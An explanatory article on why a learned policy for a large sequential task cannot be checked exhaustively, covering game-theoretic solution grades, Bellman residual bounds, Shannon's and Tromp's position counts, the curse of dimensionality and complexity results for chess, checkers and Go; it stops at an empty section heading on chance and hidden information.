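# Why a learned strategy cannot be checked exhaustively in very large sequential tasks

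## What it means to solve a sequential task and to check the solution

A sequential task is a series of decisions, each of which changes the situation in which the next is made. Chess, driving a car and operating a computer are all sequential tasks. A program for such a task needs a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation that can come up. A programmer can write the rule by hand or store it in a table, but many of the strongest systems compute it with a neural network trained on a very large number of games or trials.

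The quality of a policy depends on what it would do in every situation it could reach. In a small task, a computer can visit all of those situations and confirm that no other policy does better. Chess has far too many situations to visit, and nobody has an exact solution to compare a policy with. A program may therefore beat every opponent it meets without anyone knowing whether its play is perfect, or how far from perfect it is. Work on this problem comes from game theory, the theory of computation and engineering, and relies on a few shared definitions.

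### States, policies and values

In a simple game, five matches lie on a table and two players take turns removing one or two. Whoever takes the last match wins. The state is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. Here, it is the number of matches left and whose turn it is. The actions are "take one" and "take two". A policy, more often called a strategy in games, gives an action for each state.

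The optimal value of a state is the result that the player to move can force. In this game, it is easy to work out by starting from the end. With one or two matches left, the player to move takes them and wins. With three left, either move gives the opponent one of those winning states, so three is a losing state. With four or five left, the player to move can leave three, so both are winning states. The first player therefore wins from five by leaving three and then taking whatever remains after the opponent's move.

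Much the same ideas apply to a task with a single decision-maker and some chance, but the arithmetic is different. Suppose a delivery cart at the foot of an icy ramp carries a load that is worth 1 when it reaches the top. Each attempt at the ramp takes one step and works half the time; otherwise the cart slides back and can try again. A road around the hill always works but takes two steps, with a stop at a halfway point. A delivery on the first step counts in full, and each step of delay multiplies its worth by a discount factor g, here 0.9. The value of a policy is now its expected discounted reward. Taking the road gives 0.9. Trying the ramp until it works gives a value w with w = 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × w, so w is about 0.909. This is the optimal value, so the road policy has an optimality gap (the difference between the optimal value and the policy's value) of about 0.009.

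In a game, the best response to a policy is the opponent's policy that does best against it, and the exploitability of a policy is how much a best response gains beyond the value of the game. Suppose a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and the first player in the match game opens by taking one match instead of two. The best response takes one more and leaves three, which turns the first player's certain win into a certain loss, so the exploitability is 2. In a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss, no opponent can push a policy with zero exploitability below the value of the game. Computing exploitability in large games is a specialty of its own that developed around poker.

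### Perfect play exists, and that is all the theorem gives

A best policy must exist for a large class of games. This result is named after the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who published a lecture on chess in 1913. In the modern form given by Hamkins (2025) in *The fundamental theorem of finite games*, it states that in every finite two-player game of perfect information (one in which both players see the whole state), either one player has a winning strategy or both players have drawing strategies. Hamkins points out that this is less obvious than it looks, because the theorem equates two meanings of "chess is a draw": that neither side can force a win, and that each side has a systematic way of never losing.

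Repeating the reasoning about the matches on a larger scale shows why it holds. The rules fix the result of every finished position. A position one move earlier gets the best result that the player to move can reach, and in a finite game, repeating this step eventually assigns a result to the starting position. Textbooks often credit Zermelo with this backward argument, but Schwalbe and Walker (1997), in *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory*, translated his paper and found that it does not contain the argument. Zermelo instead described a forced win as a set of move sequences that contains a continuation for every reply Black could make. His arguments also had gaps, according to Larson (2008), in *Introduction to Zermerlo’s 1913 and 1927b*; Dénes Kőnig filled one of them in 1927, and László Kalmár proved the theorem in roughly its present form soon after.

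None of this helps anyone play. Zermelo set practical play aside at the outset and ended by saying that the value of the starting position was still an open question. The labelling procedure is a method in principle, but it has to go through the positions, and there are too many of them.

That difficulty is why "solved" needs a careful definition. Allis (1994), in *Searching for Solutions in Games and Artificial Intelligence*, separated three claims that people had been running together:

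- An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of the game under perfect play from the start, and possibly nothing else. Hex, a board game about connecting opposite sides, is the standard case. It cannot end in a draw, and an extra move never hurts, so the first player must have a win; on boards of ordinary size the argument gives no hint of how.
- A weak solution adds a strategy for each player that secures this result from the starting position.
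- A strong solution gives such a strategy from every legal position.

For the last two grades, Allis required "reasonable resources", by which he meant something like a state-of-the-art computer and several minutes per move. Without this requirement, chess would already count as solved, because a search of the full game tree would solve it given unlimited time. The survey talk *Solution Methods for Two Player Games* (2023) still uses these grades and takes "solved" to mean weakly solved by default.

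A weak solution guarantees a player at least the value of the game, but it need not win a drawn game when the opponent blunders. Even a strong solution covers only what a player can force. In *Solving the Game of Checkers*, Schaeffer and Lake (1996) proposed a further grade, "ultra-strongly solved", for strategies that also choose the moves most likely to induce mistakes in a fallible opponent.

### A complete check of tic-tac-toe

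Tic-tac-toe is small enough to show what a full check involves. Suppose someone claims that a policy for X, who moves first, never loses. The policy fixes X's move in every position, so only O's moves can vary. O has 8 squares to choose from on its first move, then 6, then 4, then 2, which gives at most 8 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 384 games, and fewer if some end early. A program can play them all and look for a win by O. When both sides can move freely, there are 255,168 possible games, so fixing X's policy removes nearly all of them.

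Schaeffer and Lake describe the same saving for checkers. A proof of a win has to cover only one good move at each of the winner's turns, but every move at each of the loser's. In the best case, this cuts the work to roughly the square root of the search space. (The square root of 255,168 is about 505, so tic-tac-toe roughly fits this pattern.) If the search space is astronomically large, its square root can still be very large.

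If the 384 lines contain no win for O, X's policy secures at least a draw. Claiming that the policy is optimal also means claiming that no other policy for X could guarantee more. To check this, the checker needs a policy for O as well and has to run it against everything X might do, which takes at most 9 × 7 × 5 × 3 × 1 = 945 lines. If none of those ends in a win for X, each policy proves that the other side cannot force more than a draw, so the value of the game is a draw. Verifying a weak solution of tic-tac-toe therefore takes at most 384 + 945 = 1,329 lines.

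The check covers only positions that arise when the player follows the policy. It does not test what X should do after a bad start, which a strong solution would have to include.

### Checking one state at a time

Playing out every line gets awkward when a task can loop, as the cart's does on the ramp. The usual alternative is a condition on single states, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman. Write V(s) for the optimal value of state s, r(s, a) for the expected immediate reward of action a, and P(s′ | s, a) for the probability that the next state is s′. Then the Bellman optimality equation is

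V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + g × Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ], with the sum over all next states s′.

In words, the value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state. If g is below 1 and rewards are bounded, only the optimal values satisfy the equation in every state.

In the cart example, the road policy is worth 0.9 at the foot of the ramp and 1 at the halfway point. These values satisfy the equation at the halfway point but not at the foot. There, trying the ramp once and taking the road if that fails would give 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.905. The two sides of the equation differ by 0.005, so the road policy is not optimal.

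Such a difference is the Bellman residual (or Bellman error) at a state. Small residuals everywhere imply a good policy, and the argument is short. Let U be any estimate of the optimal values whose residual is at most e in every state. Let the policy be greedy with respect to U, meaning that in each state it takes the action that makes the bracket largest when U stands in for V. Three steps bound its loss:

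1. Call the largest difference between U and V, over all states, d. Replacing V by U on the right-hand side changes that side by at most g × d, because the future enters only as an average multiplied by g, and taking a maximum cannot enlarge the difference. V satisfies the equation exactly and U satisfies it within e, so d ≤ g × d + e. Hence d ≤ e/(1−g).
2. Let W be the value that the greedy policy really achieves. W satisfies a simpler equation with no maximum in it, since the policy has already fixed the action. The greedy action is the one that attains the maximum, so U satisfies this simpler equation within e too, and the same reasoning gives a difference between U and W of at most e/(1−g).
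3. V is within e/(1−g) of U, and U is within e/(1−g) of W. So the greedy policy is within 2e/(1−g) of optimal from every state.

The lecture notes *Upper bounds on policy loss* contain the first step, and Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, prove the fixed-policy bound used in the second. If rewards are between 0 and 1, g = 0.99 and e = 0.01, no policy can be worth more than 100, and the loss is guaranteed to be at most 2. The lecture notes combine their inequalities differently to get a bound of 2ge/(1−g)². For the same numbers this is 198, which is more than the largest possible loss of 100, so the bound doesn't rule out any loss.

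Even the better bound is often pessimistic. In the cart example it allows a loss of 0.1, but the policy that is greedy with respect to the road's values takes the ramp and loses nothing. Residuals are also hard to interpret because, as Fujimoto and colleagues explain, errors in neighbouring states can cancel. With g = 0.99, an estimate that is too high by 100 in every state has a residual of 1, while an estimate that is off by 1 in a random direction in each state has residuals that also average 1 in size.

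For games without discounting, g is 1 and the bound is useless, so an exact check replaces it. A table of wins, draws and losses is correct if it agrees with the rules at every finished position and every other entry equals the best entry among its successors for the player to move. This follows from the same backward reasoning as with the matches.

### Why the condition has to hold in every state

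Each of these checks is local and takes little computation, but there is one for every state. Testing the equation on only a sample can miss arbitrarily large errors in the values, as Fujimoto and colleagues show with a two-state example. All rewards are zero, so the true values are zero, and the data contain only the step from the first state to the second. If the first state is given the value C and the second the value C/g, the equation holds exactly on the data, since C = g × C/g, however large C is. The equation fails at the second state, but the data include no step from that state.

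The wrong value can also lead to a wrong decision. Suppose the first state has another action that gives a reward of 1 and ends the task. If C is greater than 1, the greedy policy passes over this action for a reward that doesn't exist and receives nothing, even though the residual was zero in every state tested. A single visit to the second state could expose the mistake, but the tests did not include that state.

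The situation is worse with an opponent, because the opponent chooses which states come up. Suppose X's tic-tac-toe policy is sound in 383 of its 384 lines but fails to block O's final threat in the other one. An opponent who picks squares at random will reach that line about once in 384 games. An opponent who plays a best response will reach it every time, so X will lose every game when it could have drawn.

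A sample of states can be enough to check the value of a fixed policy. Fujimoto and colleagues show that the value error at a state is an average of the residuals over the states and actions the policy visits from there, divided by 1−g, so states it never reaches don't affect it. But checking that a policy is optimal means comparing it with others, and a better one may pass through the states this policy avoids. Even for a fixed policy, in their experiments on standard benchmarks, training that minimized the residual directly produced lower residuals but larger value errors than an iterative method.

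In *Theoretical Barriers in Bellman-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Pinon, Jungers and Delvenne (2025) studied what information sampled Bellman equations fail to convey during learning. Their task is satisfiability, which means finding true-or-false values for a list of variables so that a list of conditions all hold. The learner sets one variable at a time and gets a reward of 1 if the finished assignment works. It starts with a set of candidate value functions, uses them to guide an attempt, and after each failure discards the candidates that violate the Bellman equation along that attempt. The paper then combines K independent problems into one, so that the learner sets the first variable of each problem before any others. Each of these K variables has one right value, which the initial candidates favour no more than the wrong one.

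A failed attempt returns a zero without showing which opening choice caused the failure, so it rules out only one of the 2^K combinations. The expected number of attempts is at least 2^(K−1), which is more than 500 million for K = 30. A classical solver that derives a new logical condition from each failure avoids this exponential growth. Pinon and colleagues believe the limitation extends to practical methods such as deep Q-learning and AlphaZero, but their theorems cover idealized algorithms on constructed problems, and they concern the speed of learning rather than the checking of a finished policy. The mechanism still matters for checking, because after thousands of sampled attempts, the remaining candidates satisfy every tested equation but disagree about almost all of the untested combinations.

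### Checking an output and checking a policy

Satisfiability also illustrates the opposite case. To check a finished assignment, a checker goes through the list of conditions once. Checking a written mathematical proof is similar, since the checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones without considering how the author would have handled a different theorem. But checking one assignment cannot establish that no assignment works, because that claim covers every assignment. Similarly, when a value function gives a partial assignment the value zero, this implies that no way of completing it works.

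A single winning line in a game is an output in this sense. Anyone can replay it and confirm that the moves were legal and that White won, but the replay doesn't show what would have happened if Black had moved differently. Schaeffer and Lake recount that in 1962, after a checkers program by Arthur Samuel, a pioneer of machine learning, won a single game against Robert Nealy, who advertised himself as a master, reports spread that checkers was solved. A year later Nealy won a match against the program without losing a game, and in 1965 the program lost all eight of its games against the two players then contesting the world championship.

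Zermelo made an error at the same point. He wanted to show that a forced win never takes more moves than there are positions in the game. He argued that if a winning line passes through some position twice, White could have played at the first visit what White played at the second, and won sooner. Kőnig objected, as Schwalbe and Walker relate, that this assumes Black would also reply as Black did after the second visit. Removing the moves between the two visits shortens that one line, but a policy needs an answer to whatever Black does next. Zermelo's claim was true, and he later supplied a proof that covers Black's other replies.

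In a task with chance, random events take the place of Black's replies, and their probabilities also matter. If a cart reaches the top of the ramp at the first attempt, anyone can verify that it delivered its load. But one delivery doesn't show whether the ramp was the right choice, because the ramp might work every time or only one time in ten. If it works one time in ten, the road would have been much better.

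## From 1950: counting the positions a check would have to visit

The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, estimated how many games and positions are possible in chess. He wanted a machine that played a decent game, and he used these estimates to show why it could not play perfectly.

### Shannon's two numbers

One way to play perfectly is to work backward from the end of every possible game. Shannon took about 30 legal moves per position, a figure based on a large number of master games, so a move by White and a reply by Black give roughly 1,000 possibilities. A typical game lasts about 40 moves by each side, which makes 1,000^40, or 10^120, variations. A machine that examined one variation per microsecond would need about 3 × 10^106 years to choose its first move. (Shannon wrote "over 10^90 years", which is true but very loose.)

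This figure, the Shannon number, counts the ways a game of ordinary length can be played. The number of legal games is larger because a game can continue long after most players would have resigned.

The other way is a "dictionary" that lists the correct move for every position. Shannon estimated its size as 64! / (32! × (8!)² × (2!)⁶), or roughly 10^43. The numerator counts the ways to arrange 32 pieces and 32 empty squares on the board. The denominator removes duplicates, since the empty squares are interchangeable, as are each side's eight pawns and its pairs of rooks, knights and bishops. The estimate is rough because it leaves out every position after a capture and includes impossible ones with pawns on the back rank.

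The dictionary lists each position once, however many games lead to it. This makes it smaller than the tree of variations by a factor of about 10^77, but it is still far too large to write down.

### Legal positions in chess and Go

Better counts took decades because a chess position is legal only if some sequence of legal moves leads to it from the start, and this isn't always obvious from the board. For example, White can't have pawns on a2, b2 and a3 at the same time, because a pawn can reach a3 only from a2 or b2, and the pawns that started on those squares are still there.

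The computer scientist John Tromp avoided this problem by sampling. In *On the number of chess positions*, he presented a program that computes an upper bound by counting a larger set of candidate positions, and he then drew candidates from that set at random. For each one, he and his collaborators, chiefly Peter Österlund with his chess program Texel, found either a game that leads to the position or a proof that no such game exists.

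Of one million sampled candidate positions, 56,011 were legal. From this, Tromp estimated that chess has (4.79 ± 0.04) × 10^44 legal positions, at 95% confidence. His figures imply about 8.7 × 10^45 candidates in all. Multiplying that by the 5.6% that are legal, then removing 2% for positions listed more than once, gives his estimate. Tromp later gave the same rounded figure, from two million samples, in *The number of legal chess positions is ~ 4.8 * 10^44*.

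The total depends heavily on what one counts. Gourion proved that there are fewer than 4 × 10^37 legal diagrams (arrangements of the pieces) without promotion, so nearly all of Tromp's positions must involve promoted pawns. Most of these would never come up in a sensible game, but a strong solution has to cover them.

Suppose a computer could visit 10^18 positions a second, roughly the rate at which the largest supercomputers perform single arithmetic operations. Visiting 4.8 × 10^44 positions would take it 4.8 × 10^26 seconds, or about 1.5 × 10^19 years, which is about a billion times the age of the universe.

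Go has far more positions, but they are easier to count. Each of the 361 points is empty, black or white, which gives 3^361 arrangements, or about 1.74 × 10^172. According to MathWorld, an arrangement is legal if every group of connected stones touches at least one empty point, so legality doesn't depend on the history of the game. In January 2016, Tromp completed an exact count of the legal arrangements. There are about 2.1 × 10^170, or 1.2% of the total.

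No computer listed them. Tromp (2016), in *The Number of Legal Go Positions*, used a method that builds up the board gradually and remembers only what matters for the part still to come. A board with a single row of points shows the idea. Sort the partly filled rows into three kinds, and let E, A and B be how many there are of each:

- E: the last point is empty.
- A: the last point has a stone, and its group already touches an empty point.
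- B: the last point has a stone, and its group does not touch an empty point yet.

E counts the rows that end in an empty point, A those that end in a safe group, which touches an empty point, and B those that end in an unsafe group, which does not touch one yet. When a point is added to the row, the new E is E + A + B, because an empty point can follow any row. The new A is 2E + A, because a stone of either colour can follow an empty point and a stone of the same colour can extend a safe group. The new B is A + B, because a stone of the opposite colour can follow a safe group and a stone of the same colour can extend an unsafe one. A stone of the opposite colour cannot legally follow an unsafe group. A row of one point has E = 1, A = 0 and B = 2. Two points give E = 3, A = 2 and B = 2, and three points give E = 7, A = 8 and B = 4. Only the rows counted by E and A are legal when finished,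 so the numbers of legal rows are 1, 5 and 15.

Each further point triples the number of arrangements but requires only a few more additions. On the full board, the program has to store the state of a whole edge of 19 points, which takes much more memory. Tromp and Michal Koucký completed the count for the 17 × 17 board in 2006, and each further increase in board size took about five times the computing power. Chess has no such shortcut to an exact count, and Tromp told Motherboard, a technology site, that "we'll never know the exact number".

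According to the forum post *AlphaGo and the Standard Mistake in Research and Journalism* (2016), only lower and upper bounds are known for the number of legal Go games, as distinct from legal positions. A rough calculation like Shannon's, with 250 possible moves per turn and 150 turns, gives about 10^360 lines of play.

### What fixing the policy saves

Checking a particular policy takes less work than exploring the whole game. As in tic-tac-toe, the policy determines one side's moves, so only the opponent's moves can vary. Suppose chess has 35 legal moves per turn, a common estimate slightly above Shannon's, and a game lasts 80 half-moves, 40 by each side. The whole game then has 35^80 lines of play, or about 3 × 10^123. Fixing White's policy leaves 35^40, or about 6 × 10^61. Checking these at 10^18 lines a second would still take about 2 × 10^36 years.

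This count assumes what Shannon calls a pure strategy, one that always chooses the same move in the same position. A mixed strategy chooses partly at random, so a complete check has to follow every move the strategy might choose. If White's strategy picks between two moves at each of its 40 turns, the number of lines grows by a factor of 2^40, or about a trillion.

But chess has only 4.8 × 10^44 positions, so on average more than 10^17 of the 10^62 lines must end in each final position. Much of this overlap comes from playing the same moves in a different order. If White starts with the same three quiet moves either way, Black can advance the d-pawn and e-pawn in either order and reach the same position. Six moves that don't interfere with one another or change White's replies can be played in 720 orders. A checker that stores the positions it has visited has to examine what follows each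 one only once.

This works only if two positions that the checker treats as the same are the same state. In Shannon's definition, a position includes whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved, the last move, and the number of moves since the last capture or pawn move, because each of these affects what the rules allow. He left out the rule about draws by repetition for simplicity, so a checker that enforces it must also track earlier positions. The policy must also depend only on the state. A program that plays differently when its clock is low may choose different moves in the same position.

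Merging positions limits the work to 4.8 × 10^44 visits, but a fixed policy may reach far fewer positions. If the best-case square-root saving that Schaeffer and Lake described for checkers also held for chess positions, about 2 × 10^22 would remain. The imaginary computer could visit these in about six hours. But nothing guarantees such a large saving, and the six-hour estimate excludes the time the policy needs to choose its moves. If the policy took one second per position, 2 × 10^22 positions would take about 7 × 10^14 years.

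### The curse of dimensionality

Richard Bellman, whose equation appeared earlier, found the same kind of growth in planning problems such as running production lines and managing stock. *The Theory of Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1954) describes the classical approach, which is to list every feasible sequence of decisions, compute the return from each and pick the best. With 10 choices at each of 20 stages, there are 10^20 sequences.

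Bellman argued that planning the whole sequence of choices in advance demands too much information, because it is enough to know what to do in the current state. If the system has 1,000 states, a computer can work backward through the 20 stages and compare 10 choices in each state, which takes 20 × 1,000 × 10 = 200,000 evaluations.

The work now depends on the number of states, which can also grow very fast. Bellman named this problem the "curse of dimensionality" in his 1957 book *Dynamic Programming*. *Functional Approximations and Dynamic Programming* (Bellman and Dreyfus, 1959) gives the arithmetic for continuous quantities, such as positions and speeds. If a program divides the range of each quantity into, say, 100 cells, its table needs 100 entries for one quantity, 10,000 for two, a million for three and 10^10 for five. A million entries was already more than the computers of the time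 could hold.

Memory is much cheaper now, but practical tasks often have many more than five quantities. A robot arm with six joints has six angles and six speeds. Dividing each of these into 100 cells gives 10^24 combinations, which the imaginary computer could visit in about 12 days. Making each cell ten times finer raises the total to 10^36 and the time to about 30 billion years. A traffic scene with 11 cars has 44 quantities, counting two coordinates, a direction and a speed for each car. Even 10 cells per quantity gives 10^44 combinations, about as many as there are chess positions.

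Even visiting every cell wouldn't be a complete check, because a test at one point covers the rest of its cell only if something limits how much the policy's behaviour and its consequences can change within the cell.

In a task made of on/off settings, the number of states grows exponentially with the number of settings. A panel of 100 switches has 2^100 states, or about 1.3 × 10^30, and listing them at 10^18 a second would take about 40,000 years. Each additional switch doubles the time. Operating a computer involves far more states, because one kilobyte of memory alone has about 10^2466 possible contents.

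Bellman and Dreyfus stored a formula for the values instead of the large table. They wanted to trade computing time for "additional memory capacity, which does not exist". In their example with five quantities, a sum of polynomials needs 3,003 coefficients, while the table needs 10^10 entries. A neural network that estimates values serves a similar purpose, with learned weights in place of the coefficients.

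To test the method, they compared the formula with an ordinary table in a problem with one quantity. The two differed by less than 0.02 at all seven points they listed, where the values ranged from 0 to almost 9. They could make this comparison because a table for one quantity was small enough to compute. They had no such table for five quantities, where the formula would save the most.

### Large games with short checks

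These numbers all measure the work of checking cases one by one, but a task may allow a much shorter check. Suppose each of the 100 switches adds its own amount to the reward and none affects the others. A checker can then test each switch separately, which takes 200 settings instead of 2^100 combinations.

*Multi-Dimensional Maximization and Dynamic Programming* (Bellman, 1957) distinguishes three meanings of "solution": a proof that a solution exists, an algorithm for finding it, and an algorithm that finds it in a reasonable time. Bellman's example was a system of linear equations. For 100 equations, a standard formula called Cramer's rule involves sums of 100! terms, or about 10^158, so it is useless for computation. Eliminating one unknown at a time solves the same system with fewer than a million multiplications.

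Shannon gave a similar example. Suppose chess allowed a player to pass. If White has a winning first move, White can play it. If not, White can pass, and Black then faces the mirror image of White's original position, so Black has no winning move either. White can therefore always get at least a draw. This proves a bound on the value of an enormous game without examining any lines of play, but like the argument about Hex, it doesn't provide a policy.

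In Nim, a short calculation also gives the policy. Players take turns removing any number of matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. With 100 piles of up to 1,000 matches each, there are about 10^300 positions, far more than in Go, and the number grows without limit as the piles get larger. Yet the mathematician Charles Bouton published a rule for perfect play in 1901.

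The rule is to write each pile in binary and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player to move loses against perfect play; otherwise, the player to move can win. Take piles of 3, 4 and 5:

| Pile | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of ones | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The twos column is odd, so the player to move can win. Taking two matches from the pile of 3 leaves 1, 4 and 5, and every column is then even. If the opponent takes the whole pile of 5, the player reduces the 4 to 1. That leaves two piles of one match, so the player will take the last.

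The proof that this always works has three parts:

1. A move changes exactly one pile, so it changes at least one binary digit. If all the columns were even before the move, at least one is odd afterwards.
2. If some columns are odd, find the leftmost one and choose a pile with a 1 in it. Changing that pile's digit in every odd column makes all the columns even. The leftmost digit that changes goes from 1 to 0, so the pile gets smaller and the move is legal.
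3. When no matches remain, all the columns are even, and the player to move has lost.

A player who can leave every column even once can therefore do so on every later turn, until the last match is gone. A complete table of wins and losses would have to meet the same conditions, but the proof establishes them for every position at once. Shannon reports that someone had already built a machine that played Nim perfectly.

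Shannon thought that chess would probably never have a simple rule for perfect play like Nim's, because the rules of chess are so arbitrary and complicated. The number of positions in chess doesn't confirm this, since Nim can have more positions and still have a simple rule. Showing that a game has no short method takes a different kind of argument, which complexity theorists began to develop in the late 1970s.

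## From the late 1970s: how hard checking is in principle

Complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work grows as the input gets longer. Real boards have a fixed size, so theorists study chess, checkers and Go on an n × n board, where the input is any arrangement of pieces. They call a method efficient if it takes polynomial time, meaning the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the input's length. For an input of length m = 100, a method that takes m³ steps needs a million, and one that takes 2^m steps needs about 10^30.

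### Five classes of problems

Most results about games use five classes of yes-or-no questions. Variants of n × n checkers provide an example of each, mainly from *Losing at Checkers is Hard* (Bosboom, Congero and colleagues, 2018).

| Class | What it contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Questions a computer can answer in polynomial time | Can the player to move win at once? |
| NP | Questions where every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time | Can the player to move force the opponent to win on the next turn? |
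| coNP | Questions where every "no" has such a certificate | Is it impossible to force the opponent to win on the next turn? |
| PSPACE | Questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes | Can the player to move force a win if every move must capture? |
| EXPTIME | Questions a computer can answer in exponential time | Can the player to move force a win under the normal rules? |

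In the NP example, the certificate is the move itself, a series of jumps. A verifier replays the jumps and checks whether the opponent can avoid winning. In the PSPACE example, every move removes a piece, so a game has at most as many moves as there are pieces. A search that follows one line of play at a time needs to store only that line.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside PSPACE, which in turn lies inside EXPTIME. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class can be translated into it quickly. An efficient method for one complete problem would therefore give an efficient method for every problem in the class. Nobody has proved that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE, but P has been proved to differ from EXPTIME.

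### Why n × n chess takes exponential time

In 1981, Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that n × n chess is EXPTIME-complete. J. M. Robson proved the same for Go in 1983 and for checkers in 1984. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) had shown that Go is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE, but that result does not rule out an efficient method.

The stronger results start from a question designed to be hard, which is whether a program of length n, run on its own text, stops within 2^n steps. Suppose a method F always answered this correctly in far fewer than 2^n steps. A programmer could then write a program Q that runs F on its input, loops forever if F outputs "it stops", and otherwise stops at once. When Q is run on its own text, F's output is wrong either way. So F can't exist, and the proof relies on no unproved assumption.

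Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, turns this question into a game. A grid represents the run of a program, with a row for each step and a column for each memory cell. Each entry depends only on the entries for the same cell and its two neighbours in the previous row. Player L claims that the program stops in time, and player S disputes it.

1. The board shows one entry of the grid, at first the one that L's claim is about.
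2. L fills in the three earlier entries, which must produce the entry shown.
3. S picks one of the three, and play moves to that entry, one step earlier in the run.
4. At the first step of the run, L's entries must match the actual input.

If the claim is true, L wins by telling the truth. If it is false, at least one of L's three entries is false every time, because three true entries would have produced a true claim. S wins by picking a false entry each time until L's entries contradict the input. The board holds only the input, a few symbols and two numbers of about n digits, but deciding who wins means working out what happens in a run of 2^n steps.

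Fraenkel and Lichtenstein started from another game of this kind, which Larry Stockmeyer and Ashok Chandra had introduced in 1979. Each player owns some on/off switches and must flip one per turn. Each also has a list of forbidden combinations of settings and loses if the switches match one of these after their own move. Deciding who wins is EXPTIME-complete.

Zhang (2022) outlines the translation into chess in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems*. Each switch is a small cluster of pieces, and a player flips it by moving a rook. If Black's move completes a forbidden combination, White's queens can leave their clusters through exits that match the current settings, and one of them can then reach a cage elsewhere on the board and checkmate the black king. The same construction works for Black. According to *Regular Boardgames* (2017), deadlocked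 pawns keep the players to the intended moves, since a player who lets an enemy pawn capture loses, and Black can force a draw by repetition whenever White has no win.

So White has a forced win exactly when the first player wins the switch game. The translation is fast, and the board is only polynomially larger than the switch game. A polynomial-time method for n × n chess would therefore solve every problem in EXPTIME in polynomial time, which the argument about Q rules out.

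This proof depends on games that can last for exponentially many moves. Tournament chess allows a draw after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move. If such a limit grows only polynomially with the size of the board, so does the length of a game, and the problem is in PSPACE. Zhang reports a matching 1983 result by James Storer that deciding whether White can force mate within a polynomial number of moves is PSPACE-complete. Under such a limit, the guarantee is no longer unconditional, because P and PSPACE might be equal.

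Rules about repetition also affect how hard checking is. Robson's theorem about Go assumes the Japanese ko rule, which forbids only immediate repetition. Demaine, Shen and Wu (2014), in *Algorithmic Lower Bounds*, listed the complexity of Go as open under the stricter superko rule, which forbids recreating any earlier position. For chess and checkers, they report that a ban on all repetition raises the problem to EXPSPACE, the class of problems that need up to exponential memory. Under such a ban, the state includes every earlier position.

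### Checking is a puzzle for the opponent

White has a forced win if there is a move for White such that for every reply by Black there is another move for White, and so on until White wins. Fraenkel contrasts this with puzzles, which involve only a single "there is". In *Alternation*, Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer worked out how switching between "there is" and "for every" affects the difficulty of deciding the winner. This is a PSPACE problem if the game has polynomial length, and an EXPTIME problem if only the size of the position is polynomial.

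Once White's policy is fixed, the game becomes a puzzle of whether Black has a sequence of moves that beats the policy. The puzzle's difficulty depends on how the task and the policy are described.

Checking is easy if the input lists every state. A program marks each state that Black can reach against the policy and checks whether any of them is a win for Black. This takes time roughly proportional to the number of states and moves.

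But real tasks have succinct descriptions. Suppose n bits describe a state, and the rules and the policy are circuits, which are fixed networks of simple logical operations, with size polynomial in n. A neural network running on a computer can take this form. The same search could then have to mark 2^n states.

A program can save memory, though not time, with a method that Walter Savitch published in 1970. To find out whether state B is reachable from state A within 2^k moves, it tries every state M as a halfway point. For each M, it checks whether M is reachable from A and B from M, each within 2^(k−1) moves, using the same method. With n = 100, these checks are nested about 100 deep and each level stores a few 100-bit states, so a few kilobytes are enough. Checking whether a policy can lose is therefore in PSPACE.

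Checking a given policy is also PSPACE-complete. Any computation that uses polynomial memory can be turned into a game in which the state is the contents of that memory and Black's only legal move carries out one step of the computation. White's policy is to pass every turn. Black wins if the computation ends with "yes", so anyone who can check White's policy can predict the outcome of any such computation. Neither player has a choice, so all of the difficulty comes from the length of the game.

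The problem is easier when games have polynomial length. A list of the opponent's winning moves proves that the policy can lose, and anyone can check it by replaying the game. Deciding whether the policy can lose is therefore in NP, and deciding whether it never loses is in coNP.

Checking whether a policy ever loses can be hard even when the game is trivial. Suppose Black writes down 100 bits and White then chooses between a safe move and a losing one. White can play perfectly by always choosing the safe move. But consider a policy that chooses the losing move exactly when the bits satisfy a given logical formula. This policy can lose only if the formula is satisfiable, so deciding whether such a policy never loses is coNP-complete. Deciding whether a neural network can produce a forbidden output is hard for a similar reason.

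### Why confirming is harder than refuting

A single losing input, 100 bits long, is enough to refute the 100-bit policy. To confirm that the policy never loses, a checker has to rule out a loss on all 2^100 inputs, and there is no known general method that always produces a short proof of this. If every policy that never loses had a short, checkable proof, NP and coNP would be the same class. Most complexity theorists doubt that they are the same, though nobody has proved that they differ. Particular policies can still have short proofs, as the rule for Nim does.

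In long games, even a refutation of a policy may be too long to write down. If Black's only legal move adds 1 to a 100-digit binary counter and Black wins when the counter overflows, beating the policy takes 2^100 moves. Similarly, Zhang cites a proof by Yaroslav Shitov that some pairs of legal positions on large chessboards are exponentially many moves apart.

Proving that a policy is optimal also requires knowing the value of the game, as it did in tic-tac-toe. Suppose the rules of n × n chess let White claim a draw instead of making the first move. A policy that claims the draw never loses, but it is optimal exactly when White has no forced win from the given position. A method that could tell whether this policy is optimal would therefore solve n × n chess, so it must take exponential time in the worst case.

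In tic-tac-toe, a second policy showed that O could hold X to a draw. A large game may have no such policy of manageable size. If every position with a forced win had a winning policy that fit in a polynomial-size circuit, a program could try all circuits of that size one by one and check each using polynomial memory. This would put n × n chess in PSPACE and make PSPACE equal to EXPTIME, which most theorists do not expect. If they are right, some positions have a forced win but no winning policy that fits in a polynomial-size circuit.

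### Chance and hidden information

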